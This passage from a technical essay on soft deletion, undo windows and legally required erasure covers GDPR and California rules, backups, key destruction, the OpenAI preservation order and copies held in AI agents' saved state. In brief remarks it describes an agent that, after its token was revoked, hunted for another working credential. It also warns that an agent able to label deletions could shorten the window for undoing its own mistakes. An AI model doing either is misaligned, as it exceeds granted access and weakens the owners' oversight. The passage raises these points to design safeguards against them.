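| 90% | 6.9 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.95 | 0.1 |

If owners recover 90% of mistakes, an undo beats the testers' level of attention unless mistakes become six times as common. For a check as good as the classifier, that break-even multiple is below 1, so at that recovery rate the check beats the undo even if nobody becomes careless. A harness can easily use both.

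Carelessness can also reduce *r*, because people who trust the undo may stop checking results and notice mistakes too late. If the share recovered falls from 90% to 50%, the undo can offset only a 1.6-fold increase in mistakes, down from sixfold. Notifying people of the agent's deletions while they can still be undone would help keep *r* high.

The formula also assumes that the undo covers every action. Suppose an agent makes ten mistakes, each costing €1,000 if unrepaired. Eight are deletions and two are emails that nobody can recall. If the harness asks about every action and users catch mistakes at the testers' rate, the expected loss is €8,640. If the harness stops asking and adds an undo that recovers 90% of the deletions, the loss is €3,160, including €2,000 from the emails. If carelessness spreads to the emails too, the undo keeps the loss below that of asking only until mistakes increase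 2.7-fold.

Asking only about the emails would reduce the loss slightly, to €2,888, if people caught the same share of mistakes. If they read those few questions more carefully and caught half of the wrong emails, the loss would fall to €2,160.

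## Erasure that must be final: privacy law, secrets and legal holds

Undo protects people from deletions they didn't want, but someone who asks a company to erase their personal data wants the deletion to be permanent. The company still holds the data as long as it can restore a copy. Sometimes a court does the opposite and forbids a company to delete data. Trash with a single fixed retention period can't meet both requirements.

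### Why a hidden row isn't an erased one

Suppose Ada asks the shop from the earlier examples to erase her data, and the application sets `deleted_at` on her row. Her email address stays in the table, where an administrator, an intruder or an agent can still read it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, counts storage as processing, so the shop is still processing her data.

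These GDPR articles matter most for soft deletion:

| Article | What it requires | What it means for a trash |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Keep personal data no longer than its purpose requires | The window needs a reason and an end |
| 12 | Tell the person within a month what action the company took, or within three if the case is complex | The window uses up part of the time allowed |
| 17 | Erase data "without undue delay" if the person has a right to erasure | Hiding the data isn't enough |
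| 25 | By default, limit how much data the company processes and how long it stores it | Keeping everything is a poor default |

Ada has this right only on certain grounds. The European Data Protection Board's report *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) lists six. One applies if the shop no longer needs the data, and another if she has withdrawn her consent and the shop has no other legal basis for processing it. The other four cover objections, unlawful processing, a legal duty to erase, and data that online services collected from children.

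A company can refuse an erasure request if it needs the data for free expression, a legal obligation or public task, public health, archiving or research, or legal claims. *Right to erasure*, guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, gives the example of a former employee who asks their former employer to erase everything. The employer can refuse because it has to disclose salary details to the tax authority.

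The shop might therefore have to respond to a single request by purging Ada's account but keeping her invoices for tax purposes. A `deleted_at` column doesn't distinguish a row waiting for the purge from one the law requires the shop to keep, so an automatic purge could easily remove both. The EDPB also found that some companies lawfully refused a request but then failed to restrict access to the data they kept.

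The GDPR has something close to a soft delete. Under Article 18, a company can "restrict" data, which means storing it but doing very little else with it. The EDPB suggests restriction for requests that a company needs time to assess. Marking Ada's row can be a reasonable first step if the shop also stops its staff and agents from reading it.

Article 25 is harder to reconcile with soft deletion by default, which the earlier sections favoured. But recovery is also a legitimate purpose, since the GDPR requires companies to be able to restore personal data after an incident and treats accidental destruction as a data breach. A short recovery window with restricted access is therefore probably defensible, but a permanent history of every change to a customer table probably isn't.

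### How regulators treat backups

Erasing data from backups is difficult because a company often can't remove one person's data without damaging the whole copy. The EDPB accepts that changing a backup isn't always advisable, but expects companies to keep track of erasure requests and apply them to any system they restore.

The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) says that erasure covers backups too, but lets a company put the data "beyond use" if it can't overwrite it immediately. Technology Law Dispatch's *The UK Information Commissioner's Office issues new guidance* (2012) lists the original conditions. The company must not intend to use the data or give any other organization access to it, and it must protect the data properly and commit to deleting it when that becomes feasible. The ICO's current guidance adds that the company should replace the backup on an established schedule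 and tell people clearly what will happen to their data.

An ordinary trash is unlikely to meet the first of those conditions, because it exists to let people use the data again. A locked backup that staff open only after a disaster is much more likely to count as beyond use.

California's privacy agency has more explicit regulations (CPPA, 2026). They require a business to respond to a deletion request within 45 days, or 90 if it explains the delay. The business can wait to erase data in a backup until it restores that backup to an active system, or next accesses or uses it for a sale, disclosure or commercial purpose. An agent that searches an old backup to answer a sales question could therefore trigger the duty to erase the data.

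Poland's regulator is stricter. According to ODO 24's *Data deletion from backups*, it wrote in November 2025 that companies must delete the data from backups too, and cited Article 25 to argue that they should choose backup systems that allow this. France's regulator, the CNIL, separates data in active use from an "intermediate archive" for data that a company rarely uses but still needs, for instance to meet a legal duty. Such an archive would suit Ada's invoices, but doesn't justify keeping the rest of her data.

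#### What 764 organizations reported

In March 2025, European regulators began a coordinated check of how organizations handle erasure. Thirty-two authorities took part, and 764 organizations answered their questionnaire. The European Data Protection Board rated overall compliance as "average" and identified seven recurring problems, including poor internal procedures, unclear retention periods and weak anonymization.

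Half of the authorities raised concerns about backups. Many organizations had no specific procedure for them and relied on old backups expiring. One authority couldn't easily tell whether some organizations met the "without undue delay" standard, because they deleted data in stages over such long periods. The EDPB says it may issue guidance on what that phrase means for backups, so no retention period is yet certain to be short enough.

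Some organizations replaced personal data in backups with random characters, which the report lists as good practice. Others only masked part of the data or swapped names for codes, which doesn't count as deletion.

Each authority chose whom to contact, and most were gathering facts rather than conducting formal investigations. The results are good evidence that these problems exist, but they don't show what share of European organizations have them.

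### California's platform for data brokers

California now lets residents send one deletion request to every registered data broker, a type of company that sells information about people who didn't give it to the company directly. CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026), from the same state agency under its newer name, describes the process:

1. A resident enters details such as an email address and phone number.
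2. The platform hashes them, which means it turns each one into a scrambled code.
3. Brokers download the codes, hash their own records in the same way and look for matches.
4. They delete what they hold about each match, apart from data the law lets them keep, and report the result.
5. If they collect the person's data again later, they have to delete it again.

Since 1 August 2026, data brokers have had to check California's deletion request platform at least once every 45 days, according to CPPA's *Delete Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP)*. IAPP's *CalPrivacy discusses DROP enforcement, data broker fee hike* reports that about 30% of them began processing requests in the first week. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Steps to Address California's Intricate DROP Mandates As Data Broker Cases Grow* mentions a newly passed law that shortens the interval to 30 days.

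More than 550,000 people had signed up by the beginning of October. CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026) reports that at least one broker had deleted data about 99% of them, and that 100 or more brokers had deleted data about 70%. The FAQ describes these as results from the first three months, although processing had begun only two months earlier.

These figures are encouraging, but they come from the brokers' own reports. Independent audits don't begin until 2028, according to the law firm Fenwick. If the same details match several people, a broker can also keep the data as long as it stops selling it.

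To keep Ada's data deleted, a broker has to keep some record of her. Fenwick explains that brokers therefore need a suppression list, which they check before adding new data. A law signed on 27 September 2026 allows other businesses to keep such lists. According to CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026), the law also extends the general right to deletion to data that a business obtained from third parties, starting on 1 January 2027. The UK right is narrower in this respect, because it covers only the data an organization holds when it receives the request.

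### One request and seven copies

Suppose the shop receives Ada's request on day 0 and marks her row as deleted. It purges marked rows after 14 days, has one replica, and keeps nightly backups for 30 days.

On day 10 a coding agent investigates a faulty sales report. It queries the customer table without the filter that excludes deleted rows and saves the result, including Ada's row, in its project folder. It deletes the file two days later. The harness keeps snapshots of the folder for another seven days, and the developer's laptop keeps nightly backups for 60 days.

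The query's result also went to the agent's model. If the shop uses OpenAI's API, OpenAI normally removes inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days, according to its *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025).

| Copy of Ada's row | Disappears on | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's exported file | Day 12 | The agent |
| Live database | Day 14 | The purge |
| Replica | Day 14, moments later | The same purge |
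| Harness's snapshots | Day 19 | The seven-day clean-up |
| Model provider's logs | Day 40 | The provider's 30-day limit |
| Nightly database backups | Day 43 | Expiry of the backup from day 13 |
| Laptop backups | Day 78 | Expiry of the backup from day 18 |

The shop could truthfully tell Ada on day 14 that it had deleted her account, but three of the copies outlast the one-month deadline. The shop may not know about the laptop.

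If the shop had purged the row on day 0, the last database backup containing it would have expired on day 29. The agent would have found nothing on day 10 and made none of its four copies. The 14-day window therefore kept the data in existence 49 days longer. An export made before the request would survive either way, which is a good reason to record what agents export.

Kissner's *Data retention in a distributed system* gives a general method for such calculations. For each copy, a company adds up the longest delays along each path from the original data and takes the largest total. A copy made by hand has no time limit unless someone sets one. The agent's file is such a copy, so the table would have no date for it if the agent had left it in place or saved it in the project's Git history.

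Copies can also feed back into each other. Kissner gives the example of a company that uses a log of recommendations to produce new ones, which it then logs. Similarly, an agent that writes a new summary each week from last week's could keep Ada's address in its memory indefinitely, even if the system deletes each summary after 30 days.

### Erasing the data again after a restore

Now suppose the shop's database fails on day 20, after the purge, and the shop restores a backup. If the backup is from day 5, Ada's row comes back with its deletion mark, so the next purge should remove it. If the backup is from the day before her request, she is listed as an ordinary customer again, and the shop may resume sending her advertisements.

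To prevent this, the shop needs a list of erased identifiers, stored outside the database so that a restore doesn't also return the list to an earlier state. A restore then works like this:

1. The shop restores the backup on a system that customers, agents and automatic jobs can't reach.
2. It deletes the data belonging to every identifier on the list.
3. A separate program checks that none of those identifiers remain.
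4. The shop opens the system for normal use.

Kissner recommends storing randomly generated user IDs for this purpose. They reveal very little about anyone, and a system can check them repeatedly. They also keep a restore from deleting the wrong account. If the list held Ada's email address and she had since opened a new account with it, the next restore would delete that account too.

A list for checking outside data can't use the shop's internal IDs, because a broker's file won't contain them. Hashing email addresses or phone numbers only partly protects them. There are at most ten billion ten-digit phone numbers, so someone who obtained the list and knew the hashing method could hash every possible number and look for matches. Mixing a secret value into each hash prevents this as long as the value stays secret.

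The shop can drop an entry from its own list once no backup or other copy could still contain that person's data. A suppression list has to last longer, because someone could supply the same data again years later.

The same check is also useful when nothing has been restored. Kissner warns that systems can lose deletion notices when a program crashes or a queue overflows, and says the program that checks for leftovers should be as independent as possible of the one that deletes. According to InfoQ, Netflix's deletion platform tracks its "maximum retention overrun". The platform also keeps a 30-day journal of deleted records, which for a legal erasure counts as another copy with its own end date.

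### Destroying a key instead of the data

If a company encrypts each person's data with a separate key, it can later erase that data by destroying the key, even in places it can't easily edit. If the shop had done this, Ada's row in every database backup would have become unreadable as soon as the shop destroyed her key, instead of on day 43.

This works only if nobody has kept the key or a readable copy of the data:

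- **Readable copies.** The agent's export contained ordinary text, so destroying the key wouldn't have affected it or any of the copies made from it. Most secrets in the agent-memory experiment described earlier survived in a similar way, through copies that the destroyed keys didn't cover.
- **Copies of the key.** If the shop backs up its keys for 30 days, it can restore Ada's key during that time. If it doesn't back them up, a failure of the key store could make every customer's data unreadable.
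- **Protection against mistakes.** The waiting periods that protect keys at AWS and Azure from an agent's mistake also postpone an erasure, by up to 90 days in Azure's case.
- **Shared records.** An invoice or a message may concern two people. Destroying one person's key could then take away data that the other has a right to keep.

The encrypted data also stays where it was, so the erasure lasts only until someone breaks the encryption. The EDPB recommends that organizations verify an erasure and be able to demonstrate it. With this method, they would need to account for every copy of the key, which is probably easier than finding every copy of the data but still takes planning.

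### When a court forbids deletion

A legal hold is an instruction to preserve material that may be evidence. It blocks the purge, even if the retention window has ended or the person concerned has asked for erasure.

The New York Times and other news organizations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. In January 2025 they asked the court to order OpenAI to preserve all of ChatGPT's output logs. The judge refused, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymize the chats that users wanted to delete. OpenAI objected to a broad order, citing privacy laws and its users' wishes.

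OpenAI's later replies still didn't say whether it would preserve the deleted chats. On 13 May 2025, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Magistrate Judge Wang (2025) ordered the company to preserve and separate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

Until then, a deleted chat disappeared from the user's account immediately and from OpenAI's systems within 30 days. Under the order, it still disappeared from the account, but OpenAI kept it in a separate store. OpenAI said only a small, audited legal and security team could access this data. The order covered most consumer accounts and ordinary API customers, but not Enterprise and Edu accounts or API customers whose contracts required OpenAI to store nothing.

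OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025 under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside. *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, by Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, adds that the agreement excluded conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and continued preservation for certain listed accounts.

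OpenAI says the remaining data dates from April to September 2025, although the court issued its order in mid-May. The 30-day window probably explains the earlier start, since chats deleted from mid-April onwards would not yet have been purged. If so, a shorter window would have left fewer deleted chats to preserve.

In July 2026 the news organizations asked the court to punish OpenAI, according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). They accuse it of deleting conversation logs and concealing tools that could search for their content, as Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reported.

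A legal hold in one country can conflict with an erasure duty in another. The GDPR's exception for legal obligations covers duties under EU or member-state law, so an American court order doesn't automatically qualify. The exception for legal claims might apply, but a company would have to justify it for the data in question. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to build controls that can pause deletion by user, region or product line, because a single switch for all deletion would also stop many purges that the hold doesn't cover.

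Legal holds also need to apply to agents. The task of clearing old logs to save space gives an agent no information about a lawsuit, and a notice to staff won't stop the agent from deleting logs under hold. A lock in the storage service will prevent the deletion.

### Secrets and personal data in an agent's saved state

The protections that make an agent's work recoverable also create more copies of data. A shadow repository saves files, a harness logs commands and their results, and a memory system writes summaries. If the log records each exact command, as suggested in the section on tombstones, a command such as `DELETE FROM customers WHERE email = 'ada@example.org'` puts Ada's address in the log. Using her internal ID would avoid this. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the log, so removing an address from it requires a different account.

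Ding and colleagues list five rules that agents with lasting state should follow. One is "deletion propagation", which means that a deletion also reaches derived copies. They also count credentials as part of an agent's state, since a stored credential can grant access long after its owner meant that access to end.

Passwords and API tokens need different treatment from personal data. If an agent publishes a file containing a live token, moving the file to the trash leaves the token readable there, and even a hard delete doesn't help if someone has already copied the token. The owner should revoke the token first, then issue a replacement and check how the old one was used. Once the token no longer works, copies in old snapshots do little harm.

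Nobody can revoke Ada's home address or medical history, so copies of personal data have to be erased. Erasing them is still worthwhile after a leak because it limits how many more people see them.

Restoring an old snapshot can also bring back a revoked token. The program that uses the token then fails, and an agent may search for another credential that works, as the agent in the PocketOS case did. It is better to keep tokens in a separate store and have programs fetch the current one from there, so that neither the files nor their snapshots contain tokens.

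### A separate route to hard deletion

An agent that can't purge anything can't carry out an erasure request either. Giving every agent that power would undo the protection described in the section on retention windows, so erasure needs its own route:

1. An agent or employee recognizes the request and passes it on.
2. An authorized person confirms who made it and checks for exceptions and legal holds.
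3. The system immediately hides the data from staff and from all other agents.
4. A purge service with its own credentials deletes the data from each store and adds the identifier to the list of erasures.
5. A separate program checks the stores and reports any copies that remain.

The first step is to recognize an erasure request, which is easy to miss. According to the ICO, a person can make one in speech or writing, to any part of an organization, without mentioning erasure or the law. An agent that answers customers' emails could easily be the first to receive one. If it files "please get rid of everything you have on me" as a complaint, the one-month time limit for responding probably keeps running.

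The identity check matters because a false request could destroy someone else's data, and a convincing email could fool an agent that is able to purge accounts on request. Both the UK and California rules let organizations ask for proof of identity. An agent can still do much of the work, such as listing the places where Ada's data might be, without having the credentials to delete it.

### Short windows and long ones

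Short trash windows make it easier to meet the erasure deadline. The ICO suggests that organizations wanting a fixed number of days work to 28, because months vary in length. A 30-day trash window exceeds that even before any backups expire. A company could remove every copy within 28 days by combining a seven-day window with 21-day backups, provided that no agent had made further copies. Short windows also leave less data that intruders can steal, agents can read or courts can order preserved.

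Long windows help because people often notice mistakes late. In the earlier example with mixed delays, cutting the window from 30 days to seven for all deletions, to meet a deadline that applies to only some, would raise the share of permanent losses from 2% to 7%. Those losses may include personal data that people wanted the company to keep.

The window should therefore depend on why someone deleted the data. If an agent was tidying a customer database, 30 days may be reasonable. If Ada asked for erasure and the shop has confirmed her identity, the shop can purge the data within days, because the identity check has removed much of the risk of a mistake.

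Some delay may still be acceptable. The EDPB describes as "interesting" a tool that moves personal data out of employees' reach when the planned retention period ends and erases it a month later. This doesn't establish that a company can take an extra month after someone has asked for erasure.

Separate windows work only if the system records the reason for each deletion. A `deleted_at` column holds only the time, so the shop would need a second column for the reason. Only the erasure route should be able to set that column to "erasure request", since an agent that could do so could shorten the window for undoing its own mistakes.
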